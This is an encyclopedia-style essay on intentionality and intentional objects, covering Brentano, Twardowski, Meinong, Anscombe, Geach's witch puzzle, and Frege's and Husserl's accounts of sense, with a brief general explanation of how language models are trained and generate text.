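# Intentionality and intentional objects: how the way a thing is thought of bears on what the thought is about, and whether machines can understand

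## Intentionality: the directedness of thought

Intentionality is the property that thoughts, and some other things, have of being about something. Speaks notes in *Intentionality* (2007) that the closest thing to a synonym is "aboutness". A child's fear of the neighbour's dog is about that dog, a farmer's hope for rain is about the weather, and a Homer reader's thought of Zeus is about Zeus, although there is no such god. Most of what happens in the world seems to lack intentionality. A puddle has causes and effects and lies near other things, but it does not seem to be about any of them.

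A thought can be about almost anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* gives the examples of dinosaurs, which are remote in time from anyone who thinks of them, and numbers, which may not be in space and time at all. Thoughts can also be about other thoughts, as when one person has a belief about what another believes. Very different states of mind can be about the same thing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* gives the example of a desire that a mosquito buzz off, but someone could also see the mosquito, remember it or regret having let it in.

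"Intentionality" is easily confused with "intention" in the ordinary sense of a plan to do something. The philosophical term goes back to the Latin *tendere*, and the idea behind it is that the mind is aimed at its objects as an archer aims at a target. Intending to mow the lawn is an intentional state in this sense because it is about mowing the lawn. Fearing a dog and remembering a holiday are also intentional states, though neither involves a plan.

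The other confusion is with "intensionality", spelled with an s, which is a feature of sentences. If Jacques Chirac kicked Lionel Jospin, and Jospin was the French prime minister in 2001, then Chirac kicked the man who was prime minister in 2001. The sentence stays true under any correct description of Jospin. But Ava may believe that Lionel Jospin is a Socialist without believing this of the prime minister of 2001, because she does not know who held the office. The place after "believes that" is an opaque context, where replacing one term for a thing with another term for the same thing can make a true sentence false. Christmas writes in *Intensionality* (1998) that truth in such contexts depends on how people talk about things as well as on which things they talk about.

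Reports of what people think are often intensional, and in the 1950s the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm tried to use this as a test for the mental. The test fails because statements about laws of nature are also intensional, and a law of nature is not a state of mind. It also misses some reports of seeing, which are not intensional even though seeing is a state of mind that is about something. For example, anyone who saw the French writer Romain Gary also saw Émile Ajar, whether or not they knew that Ajar was Gary under another name.

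### Brentano's three theses

Franz Brentano (1838–1917), a German philosopher and former priest who taught in Würzburg and Vienna, brought the idea of intentionality from medieval philosophy into modern discussion in *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874). He wanted to establish psychology as a science of its own, so he needed a way to distinguish its subject matter from that of physics. Kriegel, in *Brentano's Concept of Mind*, counts six criteria that Brentano gives for this, among them that mental phenomena have no spatial extension and that only they are open to "inner perception", the awareness people have of their own mental life. Brentano wrote that another of the six, which he called "intentional inexistence", characterizes the mental best.

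The passage that introduces it is short. The Logic Museum's *Intentional inexistence* prints the German beside the English. Every mental phenomenon, Brentano wrote there, has a "direction toward an object" and "includes something as object within itself": in love something is loved, in hate something is hated, in judgment something is affirmed or denied. No physical phenomenon, he added, shows anything like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on intentionality finds three theses in these lines:

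1. Mental states such as believing, loving and hoping are directed at things other than themselves.
2. The objects of these states have intentional inexistence.
3. All mental states, and only mental states, are directed at objects in this way.

"Inexistence" is ambiguous. It can mean existence *in* something, so that the object of a thought exists within the thought. It can also suggest non-existence, so that Brentano's point would be that people can think of things that do not exist, such as unicorns. Many philosophers have thought that this second problem motivated him. The philosopher Tim Crane argues in *Brentano's concept of intentional inexistence* that this misreads Brentano's 1874 book. The passage does not distinguish between existing and non-existent objects. Brentano held at the time that science, including physics, studies only appearances, which are signs of an underlying reality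 that science cannot reach. A heard sound is one of these appearances, and it exists in the hearing of it. The same would apply to any other object of thought, whether Paris or Pegasus. When Brentano said that "object" here does not mean a thing (*Realität* in German), he was reminding readers that he was talking about appearances.

Crane's reading fits the 1874 text well, but some scholars hold that Brentano already distinguished the object from its correlate in the mind. Late in life, Brentano protested that he had never placed the object inside the act. He wrote that it would be absurd to suppose that a man promises to marry a mere thing of the mind and then keeps his promise by marrying a real person. This is a good argument against placing the object inside the act, but weaker evidence of what he had meant decades earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Franz Brentano* also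 describes an objection his students raised. If the object of a thought is part of that thought, then a person who thinks about Paris is thinking about something in her own mind, and no two people can think about the same city.

### Pains and moods

Many later philosophers regard the claim that intentionality distinguishes the mental from the non-mental as plainly false. A pain in the ankle, for example, does not seem to be about anything. Moods raise the same doubt. Crane (1998), in *Intentionality as the mark of the mental*, quotes the American philosopher John Searle, who says that beliefs and desires must always be about something, but that a person can be nervous or anxious without being anxious about anything.

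There is a fairly good case that pains are directed at something. Crane's *Intentionality*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), describes two pains, one in each hand, that feel exactly alike except for where they are. They differ in what the mind is directed at, so pains have at least some directedness. Nor can anyone concentrate on an ache in the hand without concentrating on the hand. Phantom pains also fit this view. People who feel pain in a lost limb feel their body extending further than it does, rather than a pain in mid-air, so their pain has an object that is not there, much as a thought of Zeus does.

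Crane grants that this answer has a limit, since the nagging quality of a toothache seems essential to the toothache but does not seem to be about anything. This leaves the modest claim that every mental state is directed at something, whatever else there may be to it.

Moods are a harder case. Crane rejects the suggestion that the object of a mood is its cause, which the anxious person happens not to know, because the cause of a mental state can differ from its object. A childhood encounter with one dog may cause a later fear of a different dog, and a drug may cause someone to hate a person who had nothing to do with the drug. Following Jean-Paul Sartre, he proposes instead that moods are ways of taking in oneself and the world as a whole. The world looks threatening to an anxious person and pointless to a depressed one. Crane also challenges those who think some moods are about nothing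 to explain what anxiety with an object and anxiety without one have in common. If they share only a feeling that isn't directed at anything, then someone might in principle have contentment that feels just as anxiety feels, which is hard to believe.

A sceptic can reply that "the world as a whole" is a very thin sort of object, and that if it counts, almost any state would pass the test. So the reply about moods is less secure than the reply about pains. The doubt affects little else, since beliefs, fears and hopes are about things whatever the truth about moods. Books and signposts pose a different problem, for the "only" half of the thesis, because they are about things but have no minds. The usual answer is that they borrow their aboutness from the people who write and read them.

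### A relation with one end missing

Cleopatra cannot kiss Caesar unless both of them exist, but a reader can love Anna Karenina, a character in a novel. This contrast had come to trouble Brentano by 1911, when he reissued part of his book with an appendix. He observed that if one house is larger than another, the other house must also exist and have a size. But when someone thinks of something, only the thinker has to exist. This is even clearer when a person correctly denies that there are centaurs, because the person is thinking of centaurs and the denial is correct because there are none.

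The difficulty comes from three claims that are each hard to give up:

- To think of something is to stand in a relation to it.
- A relation can hold only between things that exist.
- People think of things that do not exist.

They cannot all be true, and Brentano gave up the first. He said that thinking of something resembles a relation but is perhaps better called only "quasi-relational". He regarded talk of non-existent things as "having being" in thought as loose but harmless, like saying that the sun rises. Crane, in *Brentano on intentionality*, sees this as a clear break with the view of 1874. If the objects of thought are appearances in the mind, every thought has an existing object to be related to. The puzzle arises only once the objects of thought are things in the world, some of which turn out not to exist. Calling thought "quasi-relational" names this difficulty but does little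 to solve it, and Brentano's students went on to disagree over whether non-existent objects have some kind of being.

Thoughts about real things are puzzling too. Ava's belief that Jospin is a Socialist is a state of Ava, located wherever she is. Yet it would be a different belief if it were not about Jospin, whom she may never have met and who may be hundreds of miles away. The puzzle is how a state inside Ava can be about another person, and about Jospin in particular.

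### Act, object and the way of thinking

In 1874 Brentano had used "content" and "object" for the same thing. His student Kasimir Twardowski distinguished the two, which helps with both puzzles. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Brentano, Franz Clemens (1838–1917)* (1998) explains Twardowski's view with the example of seeing a man called Jones. The seeing is the mental act, Jones is its object, and a visual image is its content.

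The act, its object and the way the object is thought of can each vary while the others stay the same, or nearly so. Suppose a woman sees Jones across the street. Tomorrow she may remember him or hope to run into him, which would be a different act with the same object. If the man across the street had been Jones's twin, she would have been seeing someone else, though the scene might have looked the same to her. She can also think of Jones both as the man in the grey coat and as her dentist, perhaps without realizing that they are the same man.

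For Twardowski, the content of the woman's seeing was an image, but with or without images, a thinker always takes the object of a thought in some particular way. Even a pain in the ankle presents the ankle as an ankle, and not as the arrangement of bone, tendon and muscle that it also is. This way of taking a thing is its manner of apprehension, and Gottlob Frege's "sense" and Edmund Husserl's "matter" are two accounts of it. A thought's intentional object is what the thought is about, taken as the thinker thinks of it, and it need not exist. Its real object is the existing thing, if there is one. A thought of Zeus and a thought of Pegasus both lack a real object, but they are different thoughts because the thinker has something different in mind each time. The case of the woman who sees Jones's twin and takes him for Jones shows that, when there is a real object, it is not obvious how much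 the manner of apprehension has to do with which object that is.

### What a language model is

Many of the questions that philosophers have long asked about minds now also arise for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, trained to predict text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network turns each token into a long list of numbers. Successive layers of arithmetic transform these lists, known as activations, until the network produces a probability for every token that might come next. During training, an algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that actually followed and slightly adjusts the network's numbers to make that token more likely. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers usually train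 the model further using scores that people, other models or automatic checks give its answers, which makes high-scoring kinds of answers more frequent. To write a reply, the system picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Many current models also take in images, which software converts into similar lists of numbers, and can use tools such as web search or a program that runs code, whose results return to the model as further input.

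## Intentional objects and real objects

When someone mistakes one thing for another, the thing as he thinks of it differs from the thing that is there. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe distinguishes the two with the example of a hunting accident in a 1965 paper, reprinted in *Metaphysics and the Philosophy of Mind* (1981). A man aims at a stag, but the thing he took for a stag is his father, and he shoots his father.

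A man aims at what he takes for a stag, but it is his father. The report "He aimed at his father" is true in one sense and false in another, because the man would never have described his own aim that way. The description under which he aimed, "a stag", gives the intentional object. No stag was there, so Anscombe looks for another description that still captures what he was aiming at and also fits something in the scene, such as "the dark patch against the foliage". The patch is also an intentional object, since he aimed at it under that description, but unlike the stag it exists. It was his father's hat with his father's head in it. Once such a description picks out something that exists, any true description of that thing gives what Anscombe calls the "material object", the real object of his aim. His father is therefore the real object, and would be even if the shot had missed.

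By "material" Anscombe does not mean made of matter. If someone owes five dollars, the debt can be the material object of a thought.

Suppose instead that the man is hallucinating the whole scene. He shoots at something in it, and the bullet happens to hit his father. This time his father is not the real object of his aim. His aim has an intentional object but no real object, because nothing he was aiming at, under any description, was there.

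Blurred sight makes the account harder to apply. Someone with poor eyes may see her watch only as a shiny blur, and there is no blur on the table for "a shiny blur" to describe. Anscombe answers that the watch is at least shiny and is where the blur seems to be, so enough of the description is true for the watch to be what the woman sees. She does not think it would be enough for the watch to cause the experience. If the watch somehow made the woman see a red triangle somewhere else, she would not be seeing her watch. People also see the specks that drift across tired eyes, which are real debris in the fluid of the eye. But if the debris made someone see a little red devil, Anscombe says, we would not say that he saw the debris. On her view, how a person sees a thing helps determine which thing he sees.

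### Three marks of an intentional object

Anscombe took the word "intentional" from intention in action. A person can mean to use a pen without meaning to use Smith's pen, even though the pen is Smith's. A person can also mean to put a book on the table without meaning any particular spot, or fail to write what they meant because of a slip of the pen. Anscombe found matching features in the objects of thinking, worshipping and seeing.

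An intentional object may not exist. "The Greeks worshipped Zeus" is true although there is no Zeus, whereas nobody can bite Zeus, because biting requires an object that exists. Anscombe adds that it does not follow that the Greeks worshipped nothing, since that would mean they did not worship. But what they worshipped was nothing, in the sense that no such god existed.

Even when the object exists, not every true description of it gives the intentional object. Sun-worshippers worship what Anscombe calls "a great mass of frightfully hot stuff". They would not accept this as a description of their god, so it gives only the real object of their worship. In the hunting case, the phrase "his father" likewise gives only the real object.

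An intentional object may also be indeterminate. Someone can think of a man without thinking of a man of any particular height, but cannot hit a man who has no particular height. Seeing can be indeterminate in the same way. Someone may see six buttons on a coat, but when she looks through the window she sees only a lot of snowflakes and no definite number of them. Anscombe rejects the objection that the viewer does see a definite number and just cannot tell what it is, because it treats an ordinary use of "see" as deviant. Anscombe also thinks indeterminacy helps to explain why some true descriptions of a thing do not describe it as an intentional object. Because a thought can leave a man's height open, "a man six feet tall" can be true of him without being how anyone is thinking of him.

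Crane (2001) argues in *Intentional objects* that these marks belong to intensionality, a feature of sentences, rather than to intentionality, and that they leave out belief, which any account of intentionality should treat as central. Anscombe admits that "believe" fails her definition, since a whole clause usually follows it, though she points out that "believe so-and-so to be a scoundrel" passes. The marks are a good guide to how objects of thought differ from objects of biting and hitting, but a poor definition of intentionality.

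### Ideas, contents and objects

One view is that, if there was no stag, the hunter's intentional object was an idea in his mind. Brentano's talk of "inexistence" can also be read this way. The view is attractive because whenever someone thinks of something, there is an idea that can be the object of the thought.

But the Greeks did not worship an idea. Ponce de León, the Spanish explorer, was not looking for something in his own mind when he searched for the Fountain of Youth, an example that Crane takes from the philosopher Gilbert Harman. Anscombe adds that if thoughts of Zeus are about an idea, thoughts of Winston Churchill should be too, because whether someone existed can't make so much difference to what thinking of them is. Yet a thought of Churchill is plainly about the man. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kazimierz Twardowski* describes a further problem with denials.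 People who deny that there is an ether, the substance that physicists once thought filled all of space, are right. If they were denying the existence of an idea in their minds, they would be wrong, because the idea does exist.

A defender of ideas can fairly reply that nobody could worship Zeus without some idea of him. But this makes the idea a requirement for the worship, and Zeus is still its object. Twardowski's 1894 distinction between content and object rests on this difference. He thought people confuse the two because both are in some sense "presented", and he compared this to painting. An artist paints both a landscape and a picture, so a "painted landscape" can be either some hills or a canvas.

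Twardowski's main argument was that thoughts with different contents can have the same object. The thought of the Roman town of Juvavum and the thought of Mozart's birthplace are both about Salzburg, but they present it differently. The content is in the mind and lasts as long as the act of thinking, while the object is usually outside the mind and need not exist. This solves the problem of the ether, because someone who denies the ether has a content that exists and rejects an object that does not. In *Kasimir Twardowski on the content of presentations*, Tienson describes Twardowski's notion of content as what makes a thought present one object and no other.

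Husserl, in *§45 Presentational content*, replied that the distinction "will not remotely suffice", because several different things are called content. Twardowski had treated the meaning of a word as a content in the speaker's own mind. Two people who say "Salzburg" then have two separate meanings, and it is unclear what they share. Twardowski could answer that the two contents are alike, as two copies of a photograph are, but he would still have to say in what respect they must be alike.

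Twardowski also held that every thought has an object, even the thought of something contradictory such as a round square. He needed this claim to say that the mind is always directed at an object and never merely at a content. But the claim leaves open what sort of object a round square could be.

### Objects that do not exist

Alexius Meinong, another of Brentano's students, took up that question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alexius Meinong* (2008) describes his theory of objects, published in 1904, as a systematic account of both existent and non-existent objects. On this theory, the Fountain of Youth really is a fountain whose waters give everlasting life, even though it does not exist. Meinong held that what a thing is like, its *Sosein*, does not depend on whether it exists. A scholar whom Corazzon quotes in an online bibliography of ontology rejects the common view that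 Meinong gave such things a shadowy second kind of being. On that reading, we can say that a huge sphere of uranium is heavy and round without saying that there is one.

Meinong's best support comes from ordinary reasoning. If the Greeks worshipped Zeus, it seems to follow that they worshipped something, and if Ponce de León searched for the Fountain of Youth, he searched for something. Both inferences are valid if "something" can cover things that do not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intentionality points out that two rival views have trouble with such sentences. On Frege's view, "The Greeks worshipped Zeus" is neither true nor false, because "Zeus" refers to nothing. On the view of the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, it is false.

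Russell was also Meinong's best-known critic. Linsky (2014) quotes a passage in which Russell describes Meinong as holding that every grammatical phrase of a certain kind, including "the round square", stands for an object. The round square would then be round and also, because it is square, not round. An existing golden mountain would be a worse problem, because if it has every property in its description, it must exist, yet there is no such mountain.

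Meinong's successors have good replies to these objections. Terence Parsons distinguishes "nuclear" properties, such as being golden, which help to make an object the object it is, from "extranuclear" ones, such as existence, which do not. So adding "existing" to the description of a golden mountain does not bring one into existence. Meinong's student Ernst Mally, and more recently Edward Zalta, distinguished two ways of having a property. A gold ring is golden in the ordinary way, which Zalta calls exemplifying the property. The golden mountain only "encodes" it, roughly as the specification of a house includes a roof without having one itself. An object can encode both roundness and squareness without breaking any law of geometry, because encoding them does not make anything both round and square.

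On Zalta's theory, however, Zeus is an abstract object, which exists much as a number might, and the Greeks did not think they were praying to anything like that. A follower of Zalta can reply that sun-worshippers would not accept that they pray to "a mass of hot stuff" either. This is reasonable, but the sun does at least shine on its worshippers and warm them, whereas an abstract object cannot throw thunderbolts, as the Greeks believed Zeus did.

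Crane's doubts about non-existent objects are more basic. Suppose someone thinks of a man of no particular height. If a non-existent man fits this thought, it seems fair to ask what colour his hair is. Answering "no particular colour" sounds like saying that his hair has no colour, which makes little sense. Meinong accepted that some objects are incomplete in this way. The theory can be made consistent, but incomplete men are a lot to accept just to explain how people can think of a man without having a particular height in mind.

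### A role rather than a kind of thing

The opposite view is that intentional objects are ordinary things. John Searle says that if Bill admires President Carter, the object of his admiration is Carter himself, not an intermediary. Crane agrees about Carter but argues that the claim can't be true in general. Some thoughts are about things that do not exist, so if all intentional objects were ordinary existing things, some existing things would not exist.

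Crane thinks that Searle and the followers of Meinong both wrongly suppose that an intentional object must be a thing of some kind. "Physical object" does pick out a kind of thing, and it means much the same as "physical thing". "Object of attention" doesn't work this way, since nobody speaks of a "thing of attention". A leaf, a colour and a war can all be objects of attention, and they need have nothing in common except that someone is attending to them. For Crane, "intentional object" likewise names the role of being what someone's thought is about. He thinks we can't do without the term. One person may be thinking of Napoleon's exile on Elba and another of his exile on St Helena. Their thoughts differ in content, but both are about Napoleon.

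When a thought is about something that doesn't exist, there is nothing to be its object. Gorman (2006), in *Talking About Intentional Objects*, imagines that Sophie lies to Teresa and says that she has a dog. Teresa believes her and starts to think about the dog. A boat can be an object of attention because there is a boat to attend to, but Sophie has no dog. Gorman suggests that talking about a thought's object is a way of describing the thought. To call Sophie's dog the object of Teresa's thought is to say that the truth of her thought depends on whether Sophie has a dog. He compares this with saying that the average girl in a class is over five feet tall, which is about the girls in the class and their heights, not about a particular girl called the average one.

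In *The Indispensability and Irreducibility of Intentional Objects*, Woodling defends Crane by distinguishing a thought's intentional object from its referent. The intentional object is what the thinker takes the thought to be about, and the referent is the existing thing, if any, that the thought picks out. In Woodling's example, a garage manager tells a customer that his best mechanic is changing the oil, but a machine is doing it. The customer later finds sunglasses in the car and thinks that the mechanic left them there. His thought is about the mechanic, though it refers to no one. Woodling adds that a film of the whole visit would not show whether the customer thinks that the mechanic, the manager or a stranger left the sunglasses. To know what would make his belief true, we first have to know whom he takes it to be about.

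This damages Gorman's view less than Woodling supposes, because Gorman can say that what is in the customer's mind determines the conditions under which his belief is true, whatever a film would show. Gorman has more trouble with attitudes that are neither true nor false, such as Teresa's liking for Sophie's dog. Gorman answers that liking the dog presupposes believing that it exists, but many readers admire Sherlock Holmes while knowing that he is made up.

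Crane's own view also contains a tension. Voltolini (2006), in *Are there (nonexistent) intentionalia?*, points out that Crane tries to do without non-existent objects but uses them to tell thoughts apart, such as a thought of Zeus from a thought of Pegasus. Woodling replies that there need only be thinkers who take their thoughts to be about different things. This removes the need for non-existent objects, but the difference between the two thoughts then lies in how the thinkers are thinking, and saying that the thoughts have different objects only describes that difference.

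### Whether the question makes sense

Anscombe had gone further than Crane later did, arguing that it is nonsense to ask what kind of existence intentional objects have. Her argument starts with a grammar lesson. A teacher writes "John sent Mary a book" and asks what the sentence says John sent. The answer is "a book", and that is the direct object. There is no point in asking which book, because the teacher made the sentence up. Yet the direct object is not the words "a book" either, since the sentence does not say that John sent Mary some words. So the direct object is neither a phrase nor a thing that the phrase stands for, but nobody is troubled by this or asks how direct objects exist. Anscombe thought that "The intentional object is what he was thinking of" is the same kind of statement, and that it seems to introduce a special entity only because philosophers already have names for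 one, such as "idea" and "impression".

Crane finds the comparison helpful but doubts that grammar can explain what thought and experience are like. He thinks thought is more likely to explain the grammar. Mac Cumhaill and Wiseman (2020), in *Sensation and the Grammar of Life*, answer that Anscombe, who had studied with Ludwig Wittgenstein, was interested in more than the form of sentences. Someone who leaves vegetable peelings outside a fire station and says "I am donating food to the homeless" has produced a well-formed sentence but has not grasped what donating involves. Likewise, the grammar of "see" includes how people ask one another what they see and correct each other's answers. This makes grammar a richer subject than Crane allows, but it gives little help with creatures that have no language, such as a dog looking for a buried bone.

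Mac Cumhaill and Wiseman also reply to Mark Johnston, who objects that Anscombe cannot explain what it is for two reports to have the same intentional object. They say she was not offering a theory of such objects. If two people each see a pink elephant where there is none, we can compare how the elephants look or what caused each to appear, but ordinary practice leaves open whether it was the same elephant. That may be right for elephants, but people often do think there is an answer to whether two reports are about the same god or witch.

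### The same witch

When there is a real object, it usually determines whether two people are thinking of the same thing. Two peoples who worship the moon under different names worship the same thing, whatever stories they tell about it. But when there is no real object, or nobody knows whether there was one, as with King Arthur, Anscombe thinks it is much harder to say whether two people have the same object in mind.

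The British philosopher Peter Geach gave this problem its standard form in 1967 and called it the problem of intentional identity. Suppose a local newspaper prints an invented story about a witch who has come to town. Two villagers, Hob and Nob, read and believe it. Hob concludes that the witch has made Bob's mare ill, while Nob, who has never met Hob or heard about the mare, wonders whether she killed Cob's sow. It seems true that Hob thinks a witch harmed the mare and that Nob wonders whether she, the same witch, killed the sow.

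It is hard to say what makes this true. It can't mean that there is a witch whom both men have in mind, because there are no witches. It also can't mean that Nob wonders whether the witch who harmed the mare also killed the sow, since he knows nothing about the mare. And it must mean more than that each man is thinking of some witch or other, which would be true even if they had read about different witches in different newspapers.

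A follower of Meinong would say that both men are thinking of the same non-existent witch. Parsons and the philosopher Nathan Salmon, among others, have tried to explain such cases with non-existent or mythical objects. *Which witch is which?* (2018) argues against this whole approach. One reason to doubt it is that there would be too many witches to choose from. If there is a non-existent object for every description, there is an old witch who harms mares, a young one who kills sows, and countless others. Something must make both men think of the same one, and whatever does this would already explain why their thoughts are connected.

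Gorman's approach also has difficulty here. One witch could make Hob's belief true and another could make Nob's suspicion true, so the truth conditions of the two thoughts do not link them. Asking what each man takes his own thought to be about, as Woodling does, does not help either, because neither man has to be thinking of the other.

Ninan (2024), in *A Relationist Theory of Intentional Identity*, responds by arguing that some facts about what two people believe, taken together, do not reduce to facts about what any one person believes. For comparison, two people are equally tall because of the height each has, but nothing about either person alone makes them cousins. Similarly, Hob's and Nob's thoughts may be about the same witch because of how the thoughts are connected, without any third thing that both are about.

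Ninan's view makes room for such a connection, but we would still like to know what it consists in. In Geach's example the connection seems to come from the newspaper, but a shared source can't be enough, since the story might have mentioned two witches. Similarity isn't enough either. If two peoples who had never been in contact each worshipped a one-eyed god of storms, we would hesitate to say that they worshipped the same god. The Greeks, by contrast, told incompatible stories about Zeus in different places but all worshipped Zeus, because they had inherited the name and the cult from one another. A shared history therefore seems to matter more than a shared description. But if two branches of a cult slowly come to tell entirely different stories, there may be no fact about when they stopped worshipping the same god.

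## Manner of apprehension: the morning star and the evening star

Unlike Hob and Nob's witch, Venus exists and can settle whether two thoughts are about the same thing. Yet people can think of it twice without realizing that they have thought of one thing. For several months at a time, Venus shines in the west after sunset. It then disappears into the sun's glare and reappears in the east before dawn. The Greeks called the evening star Hesperus and the morning star Phosphorus, and early observers took them for two different bodies.

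### Frege's puzzle

Gottlob Frege, a German mathematician and philosopher, used this example in his 1892 paper on sense and reference to show that there is more to a thought than the object it is about. His argument has five steps:

1. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both stand for Venus.
2. Suppose that a name contributes nothing to a thought except the object it stands for.
3. Then the thought that the morning star is the evening star is the same thought as the thought that the morning star is the morning star.
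4. But anyone can know that the morning star is the morning star without looking at the sky, whereas it took observation to discover that the morning star is the evening star.
5. So these are different thoughts, and the supposition in step 2 is false.

The astronomers' discovery was about the planet rather than the words for it. In 1879 Frege had held roughly that such a discovery is about words, namely that two names belong to one thing, but he came to reject this view. People can give things whatever names they like, and the astronomers were not studying Greek usage. A shepherd with no name for either star could have made the same discovery by noticing that each appears only after the other has gone.

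The puzzle also arises in mathematics, so it doesn't depend on the difficulty of observing a planet. Frege's example is a triangle with a line drawn from each corner to the middle of the opposite side. If the lines are *a*, *b* and *c*, the point where *a* and *b* cross is also the point where *b* and *c* cross. A student can fully understand both descriptions and still need a proof that they describe the same point.

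### Sense, reference and private images

Frege held that a name has a sense as well as a reference. The reference is the object the name stands for. The sense contains the way that object is given, for example as the bright body that appears in the west after sunset. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but they have different senses, and Frege held that thoughts are made up of senses. People had to discover that the morning star is the evening star because they couldn't tell from the two senses alone that both belonged to one planet.

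Frege explained the distinction between sense and reference by comparing it to looking at the moon through a telescope. The moon is like the reference. The image that the lens forms inside the telescope is like the sense. It shows the moon from one side only and depends on where the telescope stands, but anyone who looks through the eyepiece can use it. The image on each viewer's retina is like what Frege called an "idea", which is private. A painter, a rider and a zoologist will probably picture Alexander's horse Bucephalus differently, but they can all understand the same sentence about him.

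The comparison also shows a weakness in Frege's account, because an image in a telescope is itself something a person can look at. The philosopher Dallas Willard presses this point in *The Integrity of the Mental Act* (1994). Frege describes a sense as something outside the mind that the mind "grasps". If a thinker needs a sense to have any object in mind, he seems to need another sense to grasp the first, and so on without end. If he can grasp a sense directly, it is unclear why he can't grasp a planet directly. Frege himself wrote that grasping a thought is "perhaps the most mysterious" mental process.

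Frege's defenders can say that people normally think *with* a sense and not *about* it, just as someone looking through a telescope sees the moon and pays no attention to the image. This seems right, but it means that grasping a sense is not like being aware of an object, and Frege doesn't explain what else it could be.

### A believer who accepts only one name

Frege's distinction also explains opaque contexts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ava, who sees Hesperus shining but thinks "Phosphorus" names another planet. So she believes that Hesperus is shining but not that Phosphorus is.

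Frege said that words after "believes that" stand for their usual senses instead of their usual objects. In a report of Ava's belief, "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" therefore stand for different things, so swapping them can make the report false. This keeps the general rule that terms for the same thing are interchangeable. The drawback is that ordinary words change their reference without anyone noticing. If someone says "Ava believes that Hesperus is shining, and it is", the word "it" seems to pick out a planet, but on Frege's view "Hesperus" stood for a sense.

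We can also report Ava's belief without regard to how she thinks of the planet, by saying that she believes, *of* Venus, that it is shining. The American philosopher Saul Kripke points out in *A Puzzle About Belief* (1979) that if such reports make sense at all, they can use any name or description of the thing. By this standard, Ava also believes, of Phosphorus, that it is shining, though she would deny it.

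### Quality and matter

Husserl drew a similar distinction in *Logical Investigations* (2001; first published in German in 1900 and 1901). His example is "the victor at Jena" and "the vanquished at Waterloo", which both name Napoleon but differ in meaning. Husserl knew Frege's paper but did not adopt its terms, because German speakers use *Sinn* and *Bedeutung*, Frege's words for sense and reference, more or less interchangeably. He used both words for what Frege called sense.

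Husserl was more interested than Frege in acts of thinking, whether or not they were expressed in words. In the fifth Investigation, which he revised for *Logische Untersuchungen* (1913), he distinguished the quality of an act from its matter. If one person imagines that there are intelligent beings on Mars, another asserts it, a third asks whether it is so and a fourth wishes it were, their acts differ in quality but have the same matter. The assertions that 2 × 2 = 4 and that Ibsen founded modern dramatic realism have the same quality but different matter.

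Husserl holds that the matter of an act fixes both which object the act is about and, in a phrase that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Edmund Husserl* quotes, "the precise way in which it is meant", including the features and relations that the thinker takes the object to have. His example is the thought of the equilateral triangle and the thought of the equiangular triangle. Any triangle with three equal sides also has three equal angles, so he takes these thoughts to have the same object, yet someone could have one thought without the other. If the matter fixed only the object, two such thoughts with the same quality would be alike in everything essential. Husserl adds that the matter does not divide into one part for the object and another for the manner, since a thought can be about an object only in some definite manner.

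Husserl concludes that acts with different matter can have the same object, but acts with the same matter can never have different objects. This is his counterpart to Frege's claim that sense determines reference, and many later philosophers have rejected both.

Matter, like sense, is different from a private image. An imagined scene may sharpen or fade without any change in what the person is imagining. Husserl tests whether two thoughts have the same matter by asking whether each, taken by itself, would support exactly the same statements about the object. His own thought of Greenland's icy wastes and that of the explorer Fridtjof Nansen failed this test, although both were about the same place. The thoughts of the morning star and the evening star also fail it, because someone who thinks of Venus only as the evening star has no basis for saying that it appears at dawn.

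On Husserl's account the regress does not begin, because the matter is a feature of the act of thinking, not something the thinker must think about. He regarded meanings as abstract types, or "ideal species", and particular thoughts as instances of them. Two people who think of the evening star in the same way share a meaning much as two tomatoes share a colour. This also answers the question he had raised against Twardowski, of what two people who say "Salzburg" have in common. But the account doesn't explain how an act comes to be about Venus, because Husserl treats being directed at an object as part of what such an act is.

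### The dispute over the noema

In *Ideas* (1913), Husserl developed his notion of matter into that of the "noema", from a Greek word for what is thought. The noema of a perception is what someone perceives, just as she perceives it. Scholars disagree about what sort of thing a noema is.

The philosopher Dagfinn Føllesdal argued in 1969 that the noema is a Fregean sense, extended from language to all mental acts. On this reading, the noema is an abstract entity that directs an act toward its object but is not usually the object itself. The philosopher John Drummond instead holds that the noema is the object, considered as someone experiences it.

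Husserl's remarks about a tree seem to favour Føllesdal. Husserl wrote that a tree can burn down, but the sense of perceiving the tree cannot. If the noema were the tree, it would burn when the tree does. But Husserl also calls the noema "the perceived as such", which sounds more like the tree as seen than like an abstract entity. A defender of Drummond could add that people often say things about how a thing appears that would be odd to say of the thing itself. A house may look tiny from a hilltop, but nobody infers that there is a second, tiny house.

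*Føllesdal on the notion of the noema* traces the Fregean reading to a misunderstanding of Husserl's terminology and argues that the reading would be fatal to Husserl's method. The second argument is weaker, because philosophers sometimes hold views that undermine their own methods. The remark about the tree gives Føllesdal a good case that Husserl distinguished the sense of an act from its object, but it doesn't show that everything Husserl meant by "noema" fits Frege's notion.

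The two readings differ over what happens when someone watches Venus at dusk and again at dawn. On Føllesdal's reading, she thinks of one planet through two noemata, neither of which is the planet. On Drummond's, each noema is Venus itself as it appears to her at the time.

### One intentional object or two

Frege and Husserl both think that the thoughts of Hesperus and Phosphorus have the same object, Venus, but different senses. According to Husserl, calling an object "intentional" only means that a mental act is directed at it in a certain way. He says that when people see what they have been thinking of, it is before them "not as two objects, but as one alone". Someone who reads about the evening star and then goes outside to find it sees the very thing she had been reading about, and does not compare an intentional star with a real one.

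The alternative is that there are two intentional objects, Hesperus and Phosphorus, and one real planet. This view is natural if an intentional object is a thing as the thinker takes it to be. If Ava listed the heavenly bodies she knew about, she would enter Hesperus and Phosphorus separately. The view also treats thoughts of real and unreal things alike. In the nineteenth century, some astronomers believed in a planet called Vulcan, inside the orbit of Mercury, which turned out not to exist. Someone who thinks of Hesperus, Phosphorus and Vulcan then has three intentional objects in mind, two corresponding to the same planet and one to nothing.

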